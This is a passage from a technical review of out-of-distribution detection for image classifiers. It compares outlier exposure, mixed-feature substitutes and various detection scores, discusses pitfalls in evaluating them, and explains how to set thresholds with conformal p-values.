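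| T2FNorm | 26.5 | 12.8 | 58.5 | 51.3 | 55.7 | 25.3 |
| Outlier Exposure | 19.8 | 13.1 | 30.7 | 54.8 | 52.6 | 35.2 |
| AOE | 17.4 | 10.6 | 30.1 | 46.1 | 50.8 | 33.1 |

AOE improved on Outlier Exposure in every column, usually by about two points. The largest gain was 8.7 points, on far unknowns for CIFAR-100. Most of that gain came from house numbers, where FPR95 fell from 51.8% to 24.7%, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points between runs.

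It is less clear that preserving resemblance is the reason. Wan and colleagues also trained with random soft labels, which contain no information about which class an outlier resembles. On far unknowns for CIFAR-100, these labels reduced FPR95 to 50.2%, an improvement about half as large as AOE's. On CIFAR-10 they did slightly worse than Outlier Exposure (14.0% against 13.1%), so the form of the target does seem to matter there.

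### Mixed features instead of real outliers

Real outliers can be expensive to collect, and several methods make substitutes by blending the features of two known classes:

mixed features = λh₁ + (1 − λ)h₂

where λ is now a number between 0 and 1. The blend lies between the classes, which is where the argument for margins expects some unknown inputs to land.

PROSER, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2021, combines such blends with a reserved output called a placeholder. For a known image, training encourages the placeholder to rank second, behind the correct class. For example, if a husky image has class logits of 9, 4 and 2, its placeholder logit should be between 4 and 9. Blended features get the placeholder as their label, so it should rank first for them. If an unknown fox has a lower husky logit than a husky does, its placeholder logit may exceed its husky logit. This isn't guaranteed,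 since the fox's placeholder logit may be lower too.

Koch, Riess and Köhler note in *LORD* that a mixture of two classes can fall inside a third known class, which would teach the network to reject genuine members of that class. Filtering out such mixtures improved detection further. They conclude that blended features are a good substitute for real outliers, and recommend trying blends first to find out whether collecting real outliers is likely to be worthwhile.

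BootOOD uses blends to create a difference in feature length. It first trains an ordinary classifier until it approaches neural collapse, a state in which the class means are all about equally far from their common centre. Blends are then closer to the centre than the class means are. With ten classes in a regular simplex, for example, the midpoint between two class means is at 0.67 times their distance from the centre. An extra block then trains the blends towards one of several even shorter distances, and a penalty turns them away from the class directions. The finished detector does not need the extra block.

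The printed formulas rescale each blend's features to length 1 before comparing their distance from the centre with the target, so the loss can't shorten them directly. A reimplementation would have to change this step to match the stated aim.

Feature length was a useful score on only one of the three datasets. The table gives AUROC in per cent on near unknowns for networks trained with BootOOD.

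| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature length | 92.4 | 43.1 | 74.8 |
| Entropy | 88.3 | 83.1 | 83.0 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 89.2 | 82.3 | 84.2 |

On CIFAR-100, feature length detected unknown images worse than chance. Wang and colleagues report the best-performing score for each dataset as BootOOD's result, and say they chose it using only known validation images. An engineer can't tell from known images alone which score best detects unknown ones, and would need some other way to choose. Removing the losses on distance still lowered AUROC on CIFAR-100 by 4.2%, so those losses seem to help there, but not by making feature length a good score.

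Real outliers worked better on CIFAR-10, where Outlier Exposure reached 94.1% and BootOOD reached 92.4%. The BootOOD paper claims the opposite result on CIFAR-100. But Wan and colleagues measured an average of 88.3% for Outlier Exposure on near unknowns from the same two datasets, well above BootOOD's 83.1%. These averages are not enough to show which method is better on CIFAR-100, because Outlier Exposure's average combines 99.9% on Tiny ImageNet with 76.7% on CIFAR-10.

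### Unknown inputs unlike the outliers

The main objection to all these methods is that the network may learn to recognise only the chosen outliers, not unknown inputs in general. Koch and colleagues tested this by splitting CIFAR-100 into 60 known classes, 20 outlier classes and 20 classes that appeared only in the test. They call a test biased if its unknown images include new ones from the outlier classes, and unbiased if they come only from the unseen classes. Across several classifiers and datasets, training with outliers improved results by up to 30% on the biased tests but generally much less on the unbiased ones. The biased test still suits systems that may process the same strangers repeatedly, such as face recognition at an airport, but not a phone's face unlock, which has to reject people it has never processed.

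Wan and colleagues' results for individual test sets show that the transfer can be uneven. They took the outliers for the CIFAR networks from Tiny ImageNet-597, which shares no classes with the known data or any test set. The table gives FPR95 in per cent for Outlier Exposure.

| Unknown images | CIFAR-10 known | CIFAR-100 known |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| The other CIFAR dataset | 36.7 | 61.3 |
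| MNIST digits | 24.7 | 53.3 |
| House numbers | 1.3 | 51.8 |
| Textures | 12.1 | 55.8 |
| Places365 scenes | 14.5 | 58.3 |

The CIFAR-100 network rejected almost every Tiny ImageNet image but accepted more than half of the images in every other set. The researchers had removed shared classes, so those can't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that outliers and test images from the same collection share traits such as resizing and framing, and the network learned those traits. They can't help it tell CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, because both come from 80 Million Tiny Images. The average for near unknowns, 30.7%, is far from the rate for either of the two sets it combines.

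VOS, which uses only synthetic outliers, accepted 59.2% of the CIFAR-10 images, slightly fewer than Outlier Exposure, so training with thousands of real outliers gave no advantage on that set.

Transfer was poor on ImageNet-200 too, although the outliers came from the other 800 ImageNet classes. Compared with ordinary training, Outlier Exposure lowered FPR95 by only 2.3 points on near unknowns and 0.2 points on far ones. It accepted 41.8% of textures as known, compared with 16.9% for NPOS, another of the methods that use synthetic outliers. NPOS did worse on near unknowns, so neither real nor synthetic outliers were consistently better.

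Detectors trained with outliers can still accept trivial inputs. With a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, Vyas and colleagues' detector accepted 99.9% of images of uniform random noise, while ODIN, which uses no outliers, accepted 0.1%. The result depended heavily on how they grouped the classes. Over five random groupings, the detectors accepted 47.7% of the noise images on average, with a standard deviation of 47.2 points, which suggests that some accepted nearly all of them and others almost none. The outliers were all photographs of objects and scenes, so the detectors were never trained on anything like noise.

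Transfer seems to work better from difficult outliers to easy unknowns than the reverse. In Dhamija and colleagues' digit experiments, training with letters also protected the network against CIFAR photographs, but training with the photographs did not protect it against letters. The network has to learn the details of pen strokes to separate letters from digits, whereas much cruder features separate photographs from digits. MARVEL's results fit this pattern, since new diseases remained hard to detect after training with everyday photographs as outliers.

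Difficult outliers do not guarantee good transfer, as the ImageNet-200 results show, and keeping outliers separate from test images takes care. Liu and colleagues removed every CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 image from their outlier collection, so no picture was both known and an outlier, but other photographs of the same classes could remain. A collection of that size probably also contains many pictures that resemble the scene and texture test sets, so the low FPR95 of 3.3% may partly reflect training on such pictures.

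An engineer can check for this by dividing the outliers by source as well as by class, training on some sources and testing on the rest. If the detector rejects new images from the training sources but accepts those from the others, it has probably learned where the images came from, so more images from the same sources are unlikely to help. Wan and colleagues varied the number of outliers and found that using more did not always improve detection. They concluded that how informative the outliers are also matters.

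## Testing the detector and setting its threshold

A network trained with a margin may detect unknown inputs better than a published baseline because its designers trained it for longer, augmented the images more heavily or tried more settings, not because of the margin. Each of these usually improves classification, and better classifiers are often better detectors too.

### How much ordinary training can gain

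In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) compared accuracy on known classes with AUROC on unknown ones. They trained a small convolutional network on several standard benchmarks, using either plain cross-entropy or reciprocal points, with and without synthetic outlier examples. Across all combinations of method and dataset, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95.

That correlation overstates how much a better classifier helps detection, because the datasets differ so much in difficulty. Digits are easy to classify and unknown digits are easy to detect, while both tasks are hard on TinyImageNet. The correlation would be high even if improving the classifier on any one dataset did nothing for detection.

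A better test holds the dataset fixed. Vaze and colleagues treated 20 TinyImageNet classes as known and the other 180 as unknown, then improved an ordinary cross-entropy classifier step by step. The table gives percentages averaged over five choices of known classes, with the maximum logit as the detection score. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC |
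|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs, random crops | 64.3 | 69.6 |
| 200 epochs, smoother learning-rate schedule | 77.7 | 74.8 |
| Stronger augmentation | 79.8 | 76.6 |
| 600 epochs | 82.5 | 78.2 |
| Learning-rate warm-up | 82.5 | 78.4 |
| Label smoothing | 84.2 | 83.0 |
| Five networks combined | 85.3 | 84.0 |

Until then, papers had reported the baseline's AUROC as 57.7%, which came from networks trained for only 30 epochs and scored by softmax. A new method could therefore beat the published baseline by 25 points through ordinary good training. When Vaze and colleagues trained the reciprocal-points method with synthetic outliers in the same improved way, its AUROC on TinyImageNet rose from 78.2% to 82.5%. Its average AUROC over six benchmarks was within 0.03 points of the plain classifier's.

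However, label smoothing must have helped detection in some way besides raising accuracy. It added only 1.7 points of accuracy but 4.6 points of AUROC, whereas the first change added 13.4 points of accuracy and 5.2 points of AUROC.

On ImageNet-1K, Vaze and colleagues compared existing networks of many designs. They took the unknown images from other ImageNet classes, 1,000 close to the known classes in ImageNet's hierarchy and 1,000 distant from them. The correlation was 0.88 for the close classes and 0.63 for the distant ones. Among ResNets alone, it was 0.99 and 1.00, but ResNets differ mainly in size, so size may account for both trends.

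They also give a theoretical reason. A classifier with a low test error should be better calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right, and so should be less confident about unfamiliar classes. The last step doesn't follow, because calibration concerns inputs from the known classes. A perfectly calibrated classifier of dogs and cats can still be certain that a fox is a dog.

### When higher accuracy stops helping

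In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) kept network size and design fixed by comparing 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but in different ways. They tested 21 scores on eight sets of unknown images. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 for networks with accuracy up to 76.2%, the level reached by the original training recipe, and −0.08 for networks above it. Most of the networks in the lower range were trained adversarially, which makes a network resist small malicious changes to an image but lowers its accuracy.

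A correlation of −0.08 is too small to show that higher accuracy harms detection. But detection got much worse with some combinations of training method and score. Mixup and similar regularisation narrowed the range of the largest logits, so known and unknown images overlapped more, and scores that depend on large activations worsened the most. In SpHOR, mixup and label smoothing improved the detection of unknown birds, cars and aircraft, so their effect also depends on the data and the rest of the training.

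Krumpl and colleagues also scored correctly and wrongly classified known images separately, which helps to explain why accuracy and AUROC are linked at all. AUROC is an average over known inputs, so it splits exactly into two parts:

AUROC = a × AUROC(correct) + (1 − a) × AUROC(wrong)

Here a is the accuracy, and the two terms on the right compare unknown inputs with the known inputs that the network classifies correctly and with those it misclassifies. For the softmax score, the AUROCs for these two comparisons were 90.7% and 67.7%. If both stayed the same while accuracy rose from 64% to 84%, the overall AUROC would rise by 4.6 points, although the network would be no better at telling either group from unknown images. For nearest-neighbour distance, where the two values were 89.1% and 84.0%, the same rise in accuracy would add only one point.

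A margin that improves accuracy can therefore appear to improve detection, especially under the softmax score. If the margin lowers accuracy somewhat, a real improvement in detection may go unnoticed.

### A test that isolates the margin

The following procedure separates the margin's effect from the other likely causes of a gain.

1. **Train three networks of the same design.** The first uses ordinary cross-entropy. The second uses the new loss with its margin set to zero, keeping the normalisation, scale and everything else. The third adds the margin. Only the difference between the second and the third measures the margin. Hinge losses such as HEM lose accuracy at a margin of zero, so for them a range of small and large margins is a better comparison.
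2. **Tune each one equally.** Try the same number of learning rates, schedules and augmentations for all three. A learning rate chosen for cross-entropy had put HEM at a disadvantage, and the reverse can happen just as easily.
3. **Keep validation and test classes apart.** If tuning needs unknown images, take them from classes that appear in neither the outlier training data nor the final test. Zhang and colleagues reserve such images in their benchmark, because earlier researchers had often tuned on the test images themselves.
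4. **Repeat the training at least five times,** with different random seeds or different choices of known classes, and compare the networks within each repetition.
5. **Score every network in several ways,** including the softmax score, the maximum logit and a distance in feature space. If only the softmax score improves, the margin may merely have changed the scale of the logits.
6. **Report near and far unknowns separately,** and each test set by name.
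7. **Report accuracy on known classes,** and repeat the AUROC comparison using only known images that all three networks classify correctly.

Step 4 matters because the gains in this field are often small. Suppose the margin changes AUROC by 1.2, 0.4, −0.3, 0.9 and 0.8 points in five repetitions. The average gain is 0.6 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 1.3, so the experiment hasn't shown that the margin helps. When the known classes change between repetitions, comparing results within each repetition removes some of the noise. In the TinyImageNet experiments by Vaze and colleagues, the standard deviation of accuracy across choices of classes was nearly five points.

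The number of test images limits precision too. Rozumnyi and colleagues point out that FPR95 is a simple proportion, so once the threshold is fixed its standard error is at most

1 / (2√n)

for n unknown images. That is 2 points for 655 images and 0.5 points for 10,000. It covers only the luck of which images are in the test and leaves out the variation between training runs.

For step 6, the choice of unknown classes matters far more than their number. Vaze and colleagues found that increasing the number of unknown ImageNet classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by about 0.6 points, while switching from distant to close classes lowered it by 5 to 6 points.

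A change of score can also improve detection while lowering the open-set classification rate, which depends on correct labels as well as detection. On TinyImageNet, replacing the softmax score with the maximum logit raised AUROC from 68.9% to 69.6% but lowered the open-set classification rate from 51.4% to 50.7%. An engineer who needs both accurate labels and good detection should check both measures.

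Another check, which takes a few extra runs, is to stop the zero-margin network at several points in training and plot its AUROC against its accuracy. If the margin itself helps, the third network should lie above that curve.

### Comparing training with the choice of score

Few studies vary the training and the score independently. In an early one, *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* (2019), Roady, Hayes and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on 500 ImageNet classes and on 217 classes of Places, a collection of scenes. They combined three kinds of training with six scores. One kind of training pushed outlier examples towards equal class probabilities and short feature vectors, much like the Objectosphere loss. The table gives AUROC in per cent for that training and for cross-entropy, averaged over five runs.

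| Known data | Unknown images | Cross-entropy, softmax | Cross-entropy, ODIN | With outliers, softmax | With outliers, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Places | 82.3 | 90.6 | 91.0 | 95.7 |
| ImageNet | Other ImageNet classes | 78.5 | 85.2 | 79.5 | 85.6 |
| Places | ImageNet | 60.4 | 49.9 | 86.0 | 91.2 |
| Places | Other Places classes | 58.9 | 47.4 | 60.0 | 64.3 |

The second row is the most informative. Switching from the softmax score to ODIN, which needs no retraining, added 6.7 points. Training with outliers added 1.0 point under the softmax score and 0.4 under ODIN. Training with outliers looks much better in the first and third rows, where the outliers came from the same collection as the unknown test images.

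The choice of score could also hurt detection. On the Places network trained with cross-entropy, the Mahalanobis distance reached 71.4% on the other Places classes, while ODIN was 24 points lower and worse than chance. Roady and colleagues connect the poor results of output-based scores on Places with the network's low accuracy of 55%.

In *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) combined three kinds of training with five ways of processing the network's output. They built three tests from ImageNet. The easiest uses dogs as the known classes and very different classes as the unknowns. Another draws its known, outlier and unknown classes from the same branches of ImageNet's hierarchy.

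The Entropic Open-Set loss improved almost all the output methods. Most combinations worked well on new images from the outlier classes but did poorly on classes absent from training, especially in the harder tests. This agrees with what Koch and colleagues found on smaller datasets.

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues covers far more methods, including several from earlier sections. The figures are AUROC percentages for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K. ASH computes its score after removing most of a network's feature activations and rescaling the rest.

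| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, softmax | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Cross-entropy, nearest neighbour | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| Cross-entropy, ViM | 88.7 | 93.5 | 72.1 | 92.7 |
| Cross-entropy, ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |
| LogitNorm | 92.3 | 96.7 | 74.6 | 91.5 |
| CIDER | 90.7 | 94.7 | 69.0 | 92.2 |
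| Reciprocal points | 87.4 | 89.3 | 76.3 | 85.5 |

On CIFAR-10, LogitNorm beat every score applied to an ordinary network, and ASH was the worst in the table by a wide margin. On ImageNet-1K, however, ASH on an ordinary network beat all the training methods. CIDER, which spreads the known classes out, had a lower AUROC than plain softmax on near unknowns from ImageNet.

The ImageNet comparison is somewhat unfair to the training methods. Where no official network was available, Zhang and colleagues took one already trained with cross-entropy and fine-tuned it for 30 epochs at a low learning rate. A loss meant to shape the features from the start may do better when it is used throughout training. They also ran each method only once on ImageNet-1K, and three times on the smaller datasets.

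The effect of a training method on detection depends on the score it is paired with. In tests on ImageNet-1K, AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered copies of each image, raised AUROC on near unknowns by 1.5 points under the softmax score and by 4.0 points, to 82.2%, under ASH. On ImageNet-200, a form of mixup raised the softmax score's AUROC from 83.3% to 84.1% but lowered ASH's from 82.4% to 79.4%. Reporting only one of these scores could therefore make the mixup training look either helpful or harmful.

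### Why no score wins everywhere

Krumpl and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in AUROC came from each part of their experiment. The kind of unknown image accounted for 34%, and the particular pairing of network and score for 21%. That pairing mattered far more than the network or the score alone. Several strong scores, including ReAct and SCALE, did best or nearly best on the network trained with the original recipe, the network on which researchers usually develop scores.

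GRAM, which compares activation statistics at many layers, came second on average in Krumpl and colleagues' ranking of scores. But Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 61.7% for it on near unknowns with a ResNet-50, well below that of the softmax score. GRAM's high rank may come partly from the digits, pictures of clothing and synthetic images that Krumpl and colleagues also tested on.

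Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tried to predict which scores suit a network. They compared 22 scores on VGG-13 networks trained from scratch and on fine-tuned vision transformers, with five seeds each and four sets of known images, all small. They sorted the unknown images into near, middle and far groups by distance in the features of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. They excluded misclassified known images, which removes the direct effect of accuracy described above.

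On VGG-13, energy and the maximum logit were most often among the best scores for near unknowns. Scores that use class means or distances to decision boundaries were more competitive for more distant unknowns. On the transformers, most of the leading scores, like ViM, measure what a low-dimensional reconstruction of the features leaves out.

These differences correlated with how far the features had collapsed. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier therefore trained a simple model that uses eight measures of neural collapse, all computed on known data, to recommend scores. They trained it on results from VGG-13 networks and tested its recommendations on ResNet-18s. For each recommendation, they measured how far the best recommended score fell short of the best of all 22 scores. They report that this shortfall was 55% to 80% smaller than with the strongest single score.

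The comparison favours the recommendations, because each one lists about eight scores and the evaluation counts only the best of them. Against random lists of the same length, a fairer comparison, the reduction was about 36% for near and middle unknowns and 65% for far ones. An engineer would still have to choose among the eight or so scores. On 47 ImageNet networks and on fine-tuned transformers, the recommendations did about as well as random lists, so for now they can't replace testing on the specific network.

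### Large pretrained models

Detection results still depend on the choice of score, even after pretraining on much larger image collections. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, tested twelve pretrained transformers with ImageNet-1K as the known data. The table gives FPR95 in per cent, averaged over five sets of unknown images, for three of the transformers and for all twelve.

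| Score | ViT-L | DeiT3-L | CLIP-L, fine-tuned | Average of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 44.8 | 58.1 | 45.0 | 52.7 |
| Maximum logit | 29.8 | 65.9 | 43.6 | 53.0 |
| Nearest neighbour | 34.3 | 35.9 | 30.1 | 40.1 |
| ViM | 25.0 | 39.7 | 28.0 | 38.2 |

The softmax score and the maximum logit look equally good on average, but the maximum logit was 15 points better on ViT-L and 8 points worse on DeiT3-L. On average, both scores that use the features did much better than either.

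In a wider comparison of Mahalanobis scores, Janiak and colleagues found that accuracy was a poor guide to detection, and that models more than 10 points more accurate than others often detected unknown images no better. They also propose tuning the Mahalanobis distance without unknown images. Their method divides each feature vector by its length raised to a power β, so β = 0 leaves the vector unchanged and β = 1 gives it length 1. They use the features of known images to choose β, based on how many directions the data fill locally and how quickly the variation within classes falls off from one direction to the next. On DeiT3-L this gave an FPR95 of 33.4%, better than any score in the table.

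The choice of test images can affect FPR95 more than the choice of network. With EVA02-L, a transformer that classifies 91.5% of the relabelled ImageNet validation images correctly, Rozumnyi and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 16.9% on NINCO and 65.0% on their own set of mislabelled ImageNet images. Both results use the best of 21 scores for that test set, so an engineer who has to choose a score in advance should expect a somewhat higher FPR95. The mislabelled images are unusually hard because people had mistaken each of them for a known class. Replacing a ResNet-50 with DINOv3-7B, which has about 260 times as many parameters, lowered FPR95 on these images from 80.2% to 64.4%.

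Their experiments with models that match images and text suggest where the difficulty lies. These models can compare an image with the names of the known classes and with a list of other names. The score is the known names' share of the total similarity. The figures below are averages over eight such models.

| Names added to the known classes | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| None (best of seven other scores) | 77.8% |
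| 5,000 words from a general dictionary | 74.6% |
| About 19,600 close relatives of the known classes, from a language model | 58.6% |
| The true names of the unknown classes | 13.8% |

The detector in the last row is given the names of the unknown classes, so it isn't usable in practice. Its result shows that these models' features can separate most of the unknown images from known ones when the detector has the right names to compare them with. If an engineer can list plausible unknown classes in advance, such as the fish that live alongside the known species, that list may help more than another change of loss or score.

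### Setting the threshold on known data

The threshold should be set on known inputs that were not used for training, tuning or choosing the score. Training images are unsuitable because the margin loss has pushed them away from the decision boundaries, and new images of the same classes tend to score lower.

Conformal p-values turn such held-out scores into a rule with a guarantee. For a new input, count how many of the n held-out inputs have the same score or a lower one. Then

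p = (1 + count) / (n + 1)

If 12 of 999 held-out images score no higher than the new input, its p-value is 0.013. The rule flags every input whose p-value is at most the false-alarm rate the engineer will accept, such as 0.05. With 999 images and a rate of 0.05, it flags any input that scores below the 50th-lowest held-out score.

*ConfHit* (2026), a paper on generative design, states that the guarantee requires the held-out inputs and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. If the new input belongs to a known class, its score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has a 5% chance of falling among the lowest 50. This is true even if the network is badly trained and the score is badly chosen.

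The number of held-out images limits how strict the rule can be. With n held-out images, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). For 10 images this is about 0.09, so a rule set at 5% would never flag anything.

The 5% is also an average over possible held-out sets. The true false-alarm rate of a threshold chosen from any one set varies, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points for 999 images and 2.2 for 99. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) provides stricter p-values that allow for this variation. It also derives a bound on the false-alarm rate that holds at all thresholds at once, so an engineer can look at the whole curve before choosing a threshold.

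### What the guarantee leaves out

A conformal threshold controls how often known inputs are flagged, but it doesn't guarantee how many unknown inputs will be caught. If the threshold is set to flag 5% of known inputs, a detector that assigns scores at random satisfies the guarantee, but it also flags only 5% of unknown inputs. If a network gives foxes the same features as huskies, the detector will accept about 95% of the foxes while still meeting the guarantee for huskies. Only a test with unknown inputs can reveal this failure, and its result applies only to unknown inputs like those in the test.

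The guarantee also does not apply to each class separately. If a rare disease makes up 2% of the known inputs, the detector could flag every case and still have an overall false-alarm rate below 5%. One remedy is to compare each new input only with held-out inputs that received the same predicted label, which gives the same guarantee for each predicted label. This requires many more held-out images. With 50 per label, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.02.

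When unknown inputs are rare, most flags can be wrong even at a false-alarm rate of 5%, as the earlier example of 100 unknown inputs among 10,000 showed. For inputs that arrive in batches, Bates and colleagues prove that conformal p-values can control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false alarms. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the m p-values in a batch and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most

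q × k / m

where q is the share of false alarms that the engineer will tolerate. It then flags those k inputs. To flag 100 of the 10,000 inputs with q = 10%, the 100th-smallest p-value has to be 0.001 or less. With 999 held-out images, each flagged input would have to score below all of them. The flags would then be mostly right, but a detector that is weak on near unknowns might flag almost nothing.

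The guarantee also fails when the inputs change. After a clinic replaces its camera, for example, new images of known classes no longer resemble the held-out ones, and the false-alarm rate can rise to any level. Statisticians have extended conformal p-values to such shifts by weighting each held-out input according to how common similar inputs have become, but these weights are hard to estimate for images. It is usually simpler to collect a few hundred images of known classes with the new camera and recompute the threshold.

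A new threshold restores the false-alarm rate but not the detector's ability to separate known from unknown images. If blur has lowered the scores of known images into the range of unknown ones, more unknown images will also pass the lower threshold. Augmentation during training can improve that separation. When Zhang and colleagues counted altered ImageNet images as known, training with AugMix raised the AUROC of one feature-based score on near unknowns from 61.2% to 69.7%.

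### Common failures and how to recognise them

Most of these failures leave a visible trace in measurements that an engineer can make before or soon after putting the detector to use.

| Failure | How it shows | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The softmax has saturated | Nearly all inputs, known and unknown, score close to 1 | Use the logits, or reduce the scale or margin |
| The gain comes from better classification | It disappears on known images that both networks classify correctly | Compare with an ordinary network of equal accuracy |
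| The margin has only rescaled the logits | Detection improves under the softmax score but not under the maximum logit or a distance | Keep the simpler loss and change the score |
| The gain is chance | Its sign changes between seeds or choices of known classes | Train more networks before deciding |
| The features lack the details that mark new classes | Far unknowns are easy to detect and near ones are close to chance | Start from a broadly pretrained network, or train with similar outliers |
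| The spare dimensions carry no signal | Unrelated images have residuals no longer than those of known images | Change the training, or use a score that doesn't need the residual |
| The network has learned where the outliers came from | It rejects new images from the outlier sources and accepts those from other sources | Add sources, and hold some back for testing |
| The threshold comes from training images | False alarms exceed the target from the first day | Set it again on held-out images |
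| A rare class bears most of the false alarms | The overall rate is on target but the rate for that class is far above it | Set thresholds by predicted label |
| Conditions have changed | Flags jump after a new camera or site, and most turn out to be known classes | Collect known images under the new conditions and reset the threshold |
| Unknown inputs are rarer than in the test | AUROC is high, but people who review the flags find few unknown inputs | Accept fewer false alarms, or control the false discovery rate |
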